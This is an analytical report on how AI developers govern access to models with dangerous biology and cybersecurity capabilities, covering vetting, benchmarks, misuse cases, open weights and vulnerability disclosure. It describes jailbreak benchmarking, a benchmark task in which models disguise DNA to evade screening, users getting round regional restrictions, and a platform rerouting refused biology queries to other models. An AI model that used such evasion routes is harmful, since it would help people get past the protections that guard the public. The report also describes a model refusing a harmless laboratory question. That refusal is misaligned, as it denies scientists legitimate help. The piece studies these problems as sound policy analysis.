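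The risk of approving a malicious user also grows with the number of people approved. Suppose, for illustration, that one approved user in 10,000 is malicious. A team of 75 would have less than a 1% chance of including one, while a programme with 10,000 users would have a 63% chance. Caps on team size therefore reduce the risk from each customer, but admitting more customers raises the total risk.

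### Small laboratories and foreign researchers

Yet there are good reasons to give more customers access. In *Request access*, the application form for GPT-Rosalind during its trial period, OpenAI asked for enterprise-grade security, a process for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse and a named person accountable for safety. A large drug company already has all of these, but a four-person university group may have none, and an independent scientist can't apply as an organisation.

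Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is more accommodating to small applicants. An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a paid account and an identity check. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has public information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can show a recent contract, test report or client reference. These requirements are reasonable for a small firm but exclude any registered for less than a year.

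A developer can also help people without giving them the less restricted model. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched a free service that regularly uses its strongest models to scan open-source projects for flaws. A volunteer who maintains such a project gets the findings without having to qualify as a security professional, though Anthropic decides how to look for flaws.

Nothing comparable exists in biology, where a scan would not answer most scientists' questions. In August Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but these did not let biologists and chemists use its stronger model for professional work, so they still had to use its Opus models.

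Most researchers outside the United States had to wait longer. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind for American business customers in April. By early June it had opened its biodefence scheme to applicants from any country, but other organisations abroad could not get general access until September. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and the company was working with the government to add partners abroad. Even where access isn't restricted by country, requiring a biosafety certificate excludes scientists in countries that issue none. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and approving these scientists manually in the meantime. This is slow, but better than treating a missing certificate as a sign of bad intent.

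Identity checks can also help exclude foreigners. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reported that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. A developer with every user's passport on file could have cut off only foreign nationals and kept serving Americans.

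### Logs and confidential work

A developer relies on monitoring to catch approved users who turn out to be malicious, and relies on it more when its filters block less. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists accepting closer surveillance of their activity in exchange for access without the filters.

Many organisations that want fuller access handle sensitive data. A security team's conversations with a model may reveal unfixed vulnerabilities in its network, a drug company's may contain unpublished molecules, and a hospital has patients' records to protect. Such customers often insist on *zero data retention*, meaning the developer stores neither their requests nor the model's answers. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* said that organisations with this arrangement were not eligible for the verification programme.

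Anthropic's proposed solution is to let customers keep the logs in cloud storage they control. Anthropic says it developed this arrangement, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers. Automated systems still look for misuse, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review.

This should work well against a rogue employee, since a hospital has strong reasons to investigate someone who uses its account to attack others. It should work less well if the organisation itself is misusing its access. A firm that secretly breaks into networks for paying clients won't report its own flagged requests, so Anthropic would depend on the automated checks.

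The system was not yet generally available in early December. Until it is, organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's most advanced models can join the cybersecurity programme and keep no logs with Anthropic, as long as they use it only for internal work. Because Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of flagged activity, Anthropic admits only these exempt customers there, even though it monitors them least. It presumably trusts them more, but it doesn't explain on what grounds it grants the exemptions.

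Logs also put people with unpopular projects at risk, because every question is linked to a real name. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and auditing tools that summarise how people use a model without exposing individual conversations. Neither measure would stop a court or government from demanding the underlying records.

### Who counts as legitimate

Both companies make judgements that go beyond checking documents. OpenAI asks for research with "clear public benefit", and people can disagree in good faith about what meets that standard. A study of whether an outbreak began in a laboratory could greatly benefit the public and still embarrass the government that helps to vet applicants. There is no evidence that either company has refused anyone on such grounds, but the wording would allow it, while a rule about certificates or past work would not.

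In October the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons Anthropic might reject an organisation, including work that wasn't mainly defensive, an identity Anthropic could not confirm, and a legal environment in which someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic also took "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By early December the page no longer contained this list. Applicants can still submit better evidence after seven days, but the page mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company.

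Involving the US government is useful because an intelligence agency may know that a respectable-looking laboratory is a front for a weapons programme, which a company would struggle to discover. But it also gives one government a say over which foreign hospitals, banks and power companies can test their systems with the strongest models. Rejected applicants can use the public models or try a competitor, but that is a weak answer to this concern when only one or two companies offer similar models.

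Published figures would help outsiders judge whether these decisions are fair, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes the number of applications, approvals, refusals or removals in its programme descriptions. The closest either comes is Anthropic's statement that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the intended two weeks because of high demand. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that partners in Project Glasswing, which has since merged into the verification programme, found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. This is good evidence that vetted defenders use their access, but it doesn't show how many attackers or honest applicants the vetting kept out. Both companies could publish refusals by country and type of organisation without telling attackers anything useful.

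## Publishing test results, misuse cases, data and model weights

Counts of rejected applicants would be of little use to an attacker, but developers and researchers also hold riskier material. An attacker could learn something from test results or an account of past misuse, and rather more from the data and methods behind a dangerous finding. An attacker who downloads a model can use it immediately. Withholding some of this material can be sensible, although every omission leaves outsiders less to check.

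### What evaluators hold back

An attacker could use a full set of test results to work out which model gives the most help with a particular task. The test questions might also give the attacker ideas. Evaluators therefore tend to publish scores and withhold some or all of the questions.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three molecular biology tasks. Two are everyday work: designing pieces of DNA that join together correctly, and programming a laboratory robot. In the third, Screening Evasion, the model has to disguise a DNA sequence so that sellers' safety checks do not recognise it. The paper includes scores for all three tasks but leaves out the prompt for Screening Evasion. On that task, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.78 out of 1, while 13 human experts averaged 0.22.

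Liu and colleagues acknowledged that publishing these results could draw attention to the weakness. They defended publication partly by arguing that the tasks test abilities already documented in public literature. This is true of the two everyday tasks, but they also report that no published protocol exists for Screening Evasion, so leaving out its prompt matters more than they suggest.

Liu and colleagues worded the omitted prompt to hide its purpose, yet three models refused it every time and a fourth refused it more than nine times in ten. For this task, their claim that every model beat the median expert therefore rests on the other four models. Readers without the prompt cannot test whether a different wording would have changed the refusals or the scores.

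Wintermute and colleagues withheld far more, publishing only two of the 107 tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* and restricting access to the full set. Their charts divide the tasks by biosafety level, type of organism and kind of threat, so readers can see what the test covers without learning how each hazard is concealed. But the researchers attribute their main result to filters reacting to the wording of requests, and two examples are too few for anyone else to judge that wording.

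The most detailed rules for such decisions come from MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured how often eight open-weight models gave unsafe answers to 264 requests, first worded plainly and then rewritten using known *jailbreaks*, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. The unsafe share rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. In their October 2026 account of the test, they propose that evaluators decide what to release by considering:

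- how severe the resulting harm could be
- whether the weakness affects other models and whether someone could exploit it on a large scale
- whether anyone can patch it.

Open-weight models are particularly hard to patch because nobody can update every downloaded copy. Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm.

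They published an overall grade for each model, along with results for each type of harm pooled across all eight models. They withheld the specific jailbreaks, the rewritten prompts, the code, and each model's results on each type of harm. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results. Neither a hospital choosing among the models nor an attacker can therefore find out which one can most easily be made to help with a weapon.

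Some of this secrecy is meant to stop developers from training their models on the test prompts, which could raise scores without making the models any safer. Maple and colleagues also found that their automated grader made too many errors to support detailed results for each model. They would like to publish such results for child sexual exploitation once they can give margins of error, because child-safety experts told them that organisations responding to the abuse would find them useful. The same rules can therefore lead to more disclosure for some harms than for others, depending on who could use the results.

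### System cards and outside evaluators

Developers make similar choices in system cards. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic could describe the crop-disease exercise quite fully because the teams were designing a defence. For the exercise in planning a biological catastrophe, it reported that every plan had critical gaps, but a full list of them would show an attacker what to fix.

OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 relies more on test scores, which are easy to compare and give an attacker little to work with. But both cards also lack harmless information that would help readers. For example, OpenAI's gives no refusal rate, and Anthropic's reports a comparison group for only one of its human trials. A gap in a system card is therefore not necessarily there for safety.

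Developers can usually describe their defences in general terms. One Anthropic risk report has a chapter on known chemical and biological weapons that covers the threat, the models' current capabilities and the protections. These include real-time classifiers, later monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty, which pays people who report weaknesses. Naming these measures is much less risky than publishing the rules a classifier uses to make decisions.

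Both companies also use the *ABC-Bench* tasks and name them in their model cards. A reader may find a score for Screening Evasion in a card, but neither the card nor the published benchmark includes the prompt.

Confidential access for outside evaluators is a partial remedy. Maple and colleagues keep the prompts, answers and scoring records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. One MLCommons member organisation has already reviewed the jailbreak code. Maple and colleagues argue that verification should rest on retained evidence and independent review, not on a developer's word alone. Outside researchers sometimes need a less restricted model as well as documents. For example, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would have been much less informative if filters had blocked the participants' questions.

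Most of this access depends on the developer's goodwill. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers of advanced models to use external evaluators and to continually disclose results, risks and incidents. Even then, the public would have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the evidence. Whether that trust is justified would depend largely on who chooses and pays the evaluators, and on whether they can publish a conclusion the developer dislikes.

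### Five cases of biological research with Claude

Test results show what a model could do for an attacker, but not what people actually ask of it, which only the company's own records can show. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared this kind of evidence before.

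| Research | Claude's part | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Later edited research documents | Blocked help with the grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
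| Cataloguing and optimising venom molecules, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | Helped build the catalogue and the design software | Allowed most of it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and wrote progress reports | Allowed most of it |

Anthropic banned the accounts, which headlines reported as blocking these efforts, but in most of the cases Claude had already given substantial help. The chikungunya case also shows that a ban may achieve little. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Its operator was back within days and began sending other companies' models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. The operator had presented this rerouting as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code for it.

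Anthropic said it was withholding the researchers' institutions and countries, and the specific biological agents and techniques. It still named chikungunya, H5 bird flu and the orthopoxviruses, so it presumably meant to leave out finer details, such as particular strains and genes. It explained that the people involved were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm, and that identifying them could endanger them.

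This level of detail seems about right to me. The name of a virus gives nobody a method, and outsiders could not have assessed the cases without it. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, objected that all the pathogens occur naturally in parts of the world and threaten public health today, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. He could not have made this argument if Anthropic had written only "a dangerous virus".

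### How Anthropic judged intent

None of the scientists stated a plan to hurt anyone. Anthropic considered the research, who was funding or hosting it, and how the users behaved. In the chikungunya case, the work would take place at a military research institute, according to the application. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. Users in all five cases had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions.

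"What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The company chose caution because missing a real weapons programme could be disastrous. It could close the accounts without proving intent because breaking the regional rules was reason enough, and it gave that reason for its bans in the venom and toxin cases.

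Anthropic also argued that users who openly state malicious intent are usually unsophisticated, because a capable state programme would make its work look beneficial. It cited the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The history is relevant, but the argument is hard to test, since nothing in a scientist's conversations could clear them of suspicion if a weapons programme's research would also look innocent.

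In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) collected reactions from biosecurity experts, who were mostly cautious about intent. Koblentz said it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. To judge that, Koblentz would want to know the scientists' publication records, the institutions' affiliations and funding, and any other evidence that the country had such a programme. Hiding from Anthropic could be a sign of secret work, but it could also mean that scientists wanted the best available tool for their careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity agreed that the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the help that their American and European colleagues already get.

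Two experts who reviewed the report before its release were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI, which was a stronger claim than Anthropic had made. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Neither Volz nor Anthropic mentions an outsider who examined the conversations behind the report.

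The published evidence supports Koblentz better than Weber. It shows convincingly that scientists in restricted countries want American models for dual-use research and will go to some trouble to get them, but not that any of them was making a weapon. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not say how many of the rest it found concerning, though it could have published that number without exposing anyone.

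Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but complained that both were voluntary. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), he said the public needs to know that the most powerful models are being reviewed for serious national security risks. Publishing such cases invites embarrassing questions about why the model helped, which a company can avoid by publishing nothing.

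Anthropic also concluded from the venom and toxin cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. The cases do show that a classifier cannot distinguish research that will lead to a painkiller from research that will lead to a poison when the two look the same. But vetting would have a similar problem, because some of the scientists in these cases worked at credible institutions on state-supported research. It would at least let the company ask for the publication records and funding details that Koblentz wanted to see.

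### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

Anthropic could describe its cases without explaining how to do the research, but a scientific paper usually has to include its methods. Microsoft researchers had to decide how to publish their methods after finding a weakness in the checks that DNA sellers run on orders.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for an October workshop at the University of Washington. He worked with Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the protein designer David Baker to produce AI-altered versions of the genetic code for ricin, a poison (The Tech, 2025). When they sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, nearly all the sequences passed screening. The altered proteins might not have worked as poisons, but the screening was supposed to catch them either way.

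The team responded much as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. It worked with four DNA companies to test the screening tools and develop patches, which then went to DNA companies around the world. A preliminary account appeared in December 2024, and *Science* published the main paper on 2 October 2025, two years after the workshop. That paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), reported that the patches greatly improved detection of the altered proteins most likely to keep working.

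Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a disagreement over how much the paper should include. Some people wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and build on the work, and some wanted restraint. The researchers settled on tiered access. The paper is public, but the sensitive data and methods are available only through a controlled process that the researchers run with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

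No agency had been willing to run such an arrangement for the H5N1 papers, so finding a willing organisation was an important part of Microsoft's achievement. The decision was also easier than the one about H5N1, because companies could install a patch before most readers learned of the problem.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four patched tools on altered sequences broken into smaller pieces. Without further changes, two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), which is better than the US screening framework's standard. The other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz concluded that the tools were effective but that other screening methods were urgently needed as AI design tools advance.

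Withholding a method also works only until someone else discovers it. The *ABC-Bench* task on disguising DNA tests a skill related to the one in Microsoft's experiment, and by 2026 several general-purpose models outperformed the average expert on it. Repairing screening quickly is therefore more important than keeping a method secret for years. Tiered access can allow time for repairs and give other defenders the details they need to check that the repairs work.

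### Leaving data out of training

Data can also be dangerous because of what a model could learn from it. According to Bettelheim and Owens, scientists at several universities have warned that training a model on data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility could make it easier to create dangerous pathogens. Developers can leave such data out of training, and its holders can restrict who receives it.

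In 2025, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, with open weights. The institute had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data. As intended, Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of such viruses and the effects of mutations in human viruses. Other researchers later recovered some of the missing ability by training the model further on virus genomes, so the exclusion mainly delays capable users.

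Language models pose a different problem because dangerous passages are scattered through an enormous amount of ordinary text. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The gap persisted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had removed, far more than refusal training usually withstands.

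But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A model with web search might therefore find much of what its developer had removed. The experiment used small models, and a more capable one might work out the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering is therefore more useful for specialised details that are hard to find elsewhere than for textbook material.

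Restricting the data at its source would affect every developer, including those that do no filtering themselves. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra, a biosecurity researcher at RAND, proposed large public projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access so that legitimate scientists could obtain the datasets most easily misused. Guerra noted that biological data is now mostly free and open because people collect it for discovery and saving lives. Restrictions could slow that work, and they would do little about data that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded. They make the most sense for new experiments designed to measure dangerous traits, before anyone publishes the results.

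### Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all the safeguards described so far. A user who runs a downloaded model can leave out the classifiers. Refusal training is part of the weights, but further training can remove it. The developer can't check who is using the model, suspend an account or fix a weakness in copies it doesn't control. It also receives no records of how people use the model, so it couldn't produce a report like Anthropic's on the five cases.

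This matters more as open models improve. In Liu and colleagues' test, two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, rarely refused and scored 0.57 and 0.44 on Screening Evasion, well above the experts' average of 0.22. Maple and colleagues found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by about 21 percentage points in models with up to 31 billion parameters, although they tested only three models of this size. Models this small are also the easiest to run on modest equipment.

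Open models are useful for the same reasons. On 24 September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick published a small comparison, *Asking open models about molecular biology*, on bede.im. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models for a report on how saponin, a soap-like substance, helps remove human cells from medical samples so that laboratories can identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered.

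| Model | Quick's grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, maximum effort | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, maximum effort | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 75% | $2.15 |
| GLM-5.3, maximum effort | 75% | $0.36 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro, high effort | 70% | $0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | Refused | $0.02 |

The two researchers wrote "Soap more dangerous than previously thought?" beside the refusal. Quick wrote the test's only question and graded the answers, so the differences in the grades mean little. DeepSeek's grade fell to 60% at a lower effort setting. But the comparison shows that an unnecessary refusal can send a scientist to a model with fewer safeguards at almost no cost. Because the question was harmless, the test doesn't show how the open models would respond to a dangerous one.

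Supporters of open weights can make a broader argument from such cases. A laboratory with its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that a company will tighten a filter mid-project, and it can keep unpublished results and patients' data on its own computers. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve can use the model without deceiving anyone. Open weights also help outside testers. Maple and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because they could control what happened to their prompts, and because companies' terms of service may forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards.

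Supporters also argue that withholding one more model achieves little if people can already download a similar one. This argument about uplift is sound when the new model is no better at dangerous tasks. But it does not apply to the first model of its kind, and a series of slightly better releases could eventually provide a great deal of help. A developer would have to compare the new model with what was available before the series began as well as with the latest competing model.

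Opponents of open weights mainly argue that a mistake is permanent. A company that finds a new danger in a model it runs itself can restrict the model the same day, as Google apparently did when it added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro. With open weights, the developer has to anticipate every serious misuse before release, including any that become possible only when someone combines the model with better tools a year later. Tests before release can't rule out those later misuses, because they measure the model with the tools available at the time.

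Liu and colleagues support a compromise in which developers keep the most dual-use capabilities out of widely available models, especially open ones, and offer them to accredited researchers instead. They want every developer to block help with evading DNA screening but allow tiered access to the two everyday tasks in their benchmark. Developers of open-weight models would have to keep the blocked capability out of the model from the start, because users can remove a refusal added later. Filtering the training data is the most promising method, but nobody has shown that it works in a model as capable as today's best.

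## Disclosing software flaws that AI finds

Coordinated disclosure gives a vendor time to fix a flaw in its software, which it can usually do, before the finder publishes. AI companies now follow this procedure for flaws that their own models find. OpenAI introduced one such policy in June 2025 in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Within a year, models were finding thousands of flaws, but security researchers had designed the procedure for people who found a few.

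### From a candidate to a published flaw

Anthropic describes a procedure in which Claude searches a program and lists *candidates*, which are crashes or suspected weaknesses. An outside security firm tries to reproduce each problem, judges its severity and writes a report for the *maintainer*, the person or team that looks after the software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic labels reports that began with AI, attaches a suggested patch where it has one, and tries to agree on a pace with the maintainer before sending a project many reports.

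The maintainer then has a limited time before Anthropic publishes. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced much shorter deadlines for reports sent from January onward in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had changed its rules three days earlier, as Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure*.

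| | Anthropic, reports sent in 2026 | Anthropic, reports sent from 1 January 2027 | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Lower severity | 90 days | 45 days | The same |
| Attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait between a patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days | No separate wait, details appear on the deadline |

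Anthropic can give a maintainer who is making progress another 14 days, or another 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. It negotiates a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 30 days, or 15 under the new rules. The new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed. Anthropic did not give a deadline for those, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

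Project Zero publishes on the scheduled day whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports only five exceptions in 12 years.

A suggested patch saves the maintainer less work than one might expect, because the maintainer has to check it as carefully as the report. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws. Both models rarely succeeded. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The models might have done better on easier flaws.

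### Project Glasswing

The largest public trial of this procedure began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders instead of the public. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners in this programme, Project Glasswing. Carvão (2026) reported in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* that the company also provided $100 million in usage credits for the model.

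Anthropic announced at once that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model and the details of almost all the flaws. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found it odd that the launch research mentioned only one flaw with an entry in the public catalogue. Anthropic was following normal procedure, since naming the others would have directed attackers to unrepaired software. But the public could not check most of the flaws Anthropic said the model had found.

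Confidentiality agreements also bound the partners to secrecy at first. The partners had asked for these agreements themselves, according to an Anthropic spokeswoman quoted by Tech Brew. Anthropic loosened the agreements in May so that partners could warn people outside the programme. Financial regulators had privately pressed for this change because the programme excluded most of them, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

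### Checking a claim about a secret flaw

In May Anthropic also opened a public ledger, which lets outsiders check some of its claims later without learning the flaws now. The ledger uses a *hash*, a short string that a program computes from a document. The same document always gives the same string, and any change gives a different one. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string.

For each flaw, Anthropic records the project's name, the location of the faulty code, the severity ratings and the steps to reproduce the problem in one file, then publishes only the file's hash and a date in a ledger. It adds the severity ratings after telling the maintainer, and it names the project and releases the file when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

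A match proves that Anthropic has not altered the file since it published the hash. It doesn't show whether the entries that are still secret have any value, because the hash of a worthless report looks like any other. The date is weaker evidence because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. To confirm that Anthropic knew of a flaw in June, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger saved in June.

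Still, the ledger makes exaggeration riskier, because Anthropic never removes a hash. When it withdraws a finding, the entry stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. By November, outsiders could count 419 of these entries.

### More reports than people can check

The number of reported software flaws rose sharply in 2026, and not only in Anthropic's records. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, passed 100,000 new entries for the year in mid-November. The total for 2025 was 48,150. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German trade report, quotes a VulnCheck researcher who attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

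VulnCheck counts 1,363 of the year's flaws as exploited, about 1.4%, and says this share has stayed steady. Cisco's security researchers found a falling share, with published flaws rising 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). The Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers and the catalogue would have grown somewhat without any new flaws. By all these counts, attackers use a small minority of flaws. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited.

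A maintainer who receives a report doesn't know whether the flaw is one of the few that will matter until somebody checks. Anthropic (2026) calls human review "the rate limiting step" on the dashboard that summarises the ledger.

| Anthropic's findings in open-source software, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
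| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched after a report | 629 |

More than 60% of the reports did not go through the independent check, although Anthropic's policy describes human review as the general rule. Many of these went to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Anthropic also found that many of its reports duplicated one another, and it lowered its totals in November.

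The confirmed share, 94.2%, applies only to the candidates that the firms reviewed. It includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher about the programme. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, only 15 more than in early September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

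KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared these figures with Anthropic's dashboard and noted that VulnCheck's review ends by advertising the company's own products. The dashboard's 629 patches include the 217, and part of the difference may be flaws that maintainers have patched but whose details Anthropic has not yet released. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the reported flaws by the larger count and about 4% by the smaller. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which is unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws that haven't been reported. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. Still, even 12% is low for a programme meant to get flaws fixed before attackers find them.

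VulnCheck adds that attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and treats this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that the fixes arrived in time. The flaws most useful to an attacker may also still be secret.

### The view from curl

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program for transferring data. He wrote in May that Mythos had reported five "confirmed" flaws in curl, but that only one remained after hours of checking, and it was of low severity. By 6 November, he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and assessed 34. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still needed a decision.

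Other projects may have received better reports. Anthropic says that maintainers used to receive mostly worthless AI reports and now receive good ones. It also acknowledges that some maintainers think its severity ratings are too high.

On 26 October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws. Finders now post these in public, where more people can help judge and fix them. Over 90% of the reports curl had received in recent years were below high severity, so it now has to keep secret only the few reports where secrecy might protect someone. This is sensible for a project with few staff, provided that finders judge severity correctly before they post.

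### Why a patch can give the flaw away

Anyone who compares a program before and after a patch can see which lines changed, and the changes often reveal the flaw. Attackers can then use it against people who have not installed the patch. Silvanovich writes that AI models have made this comparison so quick that it is reasonable, if imperfect, to assume attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears.

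Project Zero used to allow up to 30 extra days for users to install a patch. It dropped this period because silence about a patched flaw can create "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic kept a waiting period but shortened it to 30 days.

Some evidence supports waiting a few weeks before publishing a demonstration of a software flaw. The security company CrowdStrike found that when attackers used a publicly available demonstration, 88% of the attacks began within 48 hours of its publication. Many attackers evidently still act on ready-made demonstrations, so the delay probably protects some users. That protection will shrink as more attackers use AI models to study patches.

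Estimates of how fast attackers move vary widely. VulnCheck put the median time from publication to exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. But the security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). The two companies are presumably measuring different sets of flaws, and neither figure alone is a good basis for a deadline.

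### Whether shorter deadlines help

Anthropic's main argument for shorter deadlines is that if one model can find a flaw, another probably will too. It reports that such rediscovery is becoming more common. Garrity noticed that someone had apparently patched several of the flaws listed in the ledger before Anthropic reported them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance each month of finding the same flaw independently. The chance over 90 days is about 3%, so keeping the flaw secret that long adds little risk. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the chance is about 49% over 90 days, compared with 20% over 30 days. But publishing the flaw on day 30 reveals it to every attacker, so the shorter deadline helps only if it makes the maintainer fix the flaw sooner. If the maintainer can't, publication exposes an unfixed flaw that attackers might not have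 found themselves.

Vendors made this objection to Project Zero. They also warned that they would have to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones reported by others, and that vendors who could not meet a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in its cuts over more than a year. Anthropic gave maintainers about six weeks' notice of a 30-day deadline, but it has enforced its deadlines loosely so far. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were overdue.

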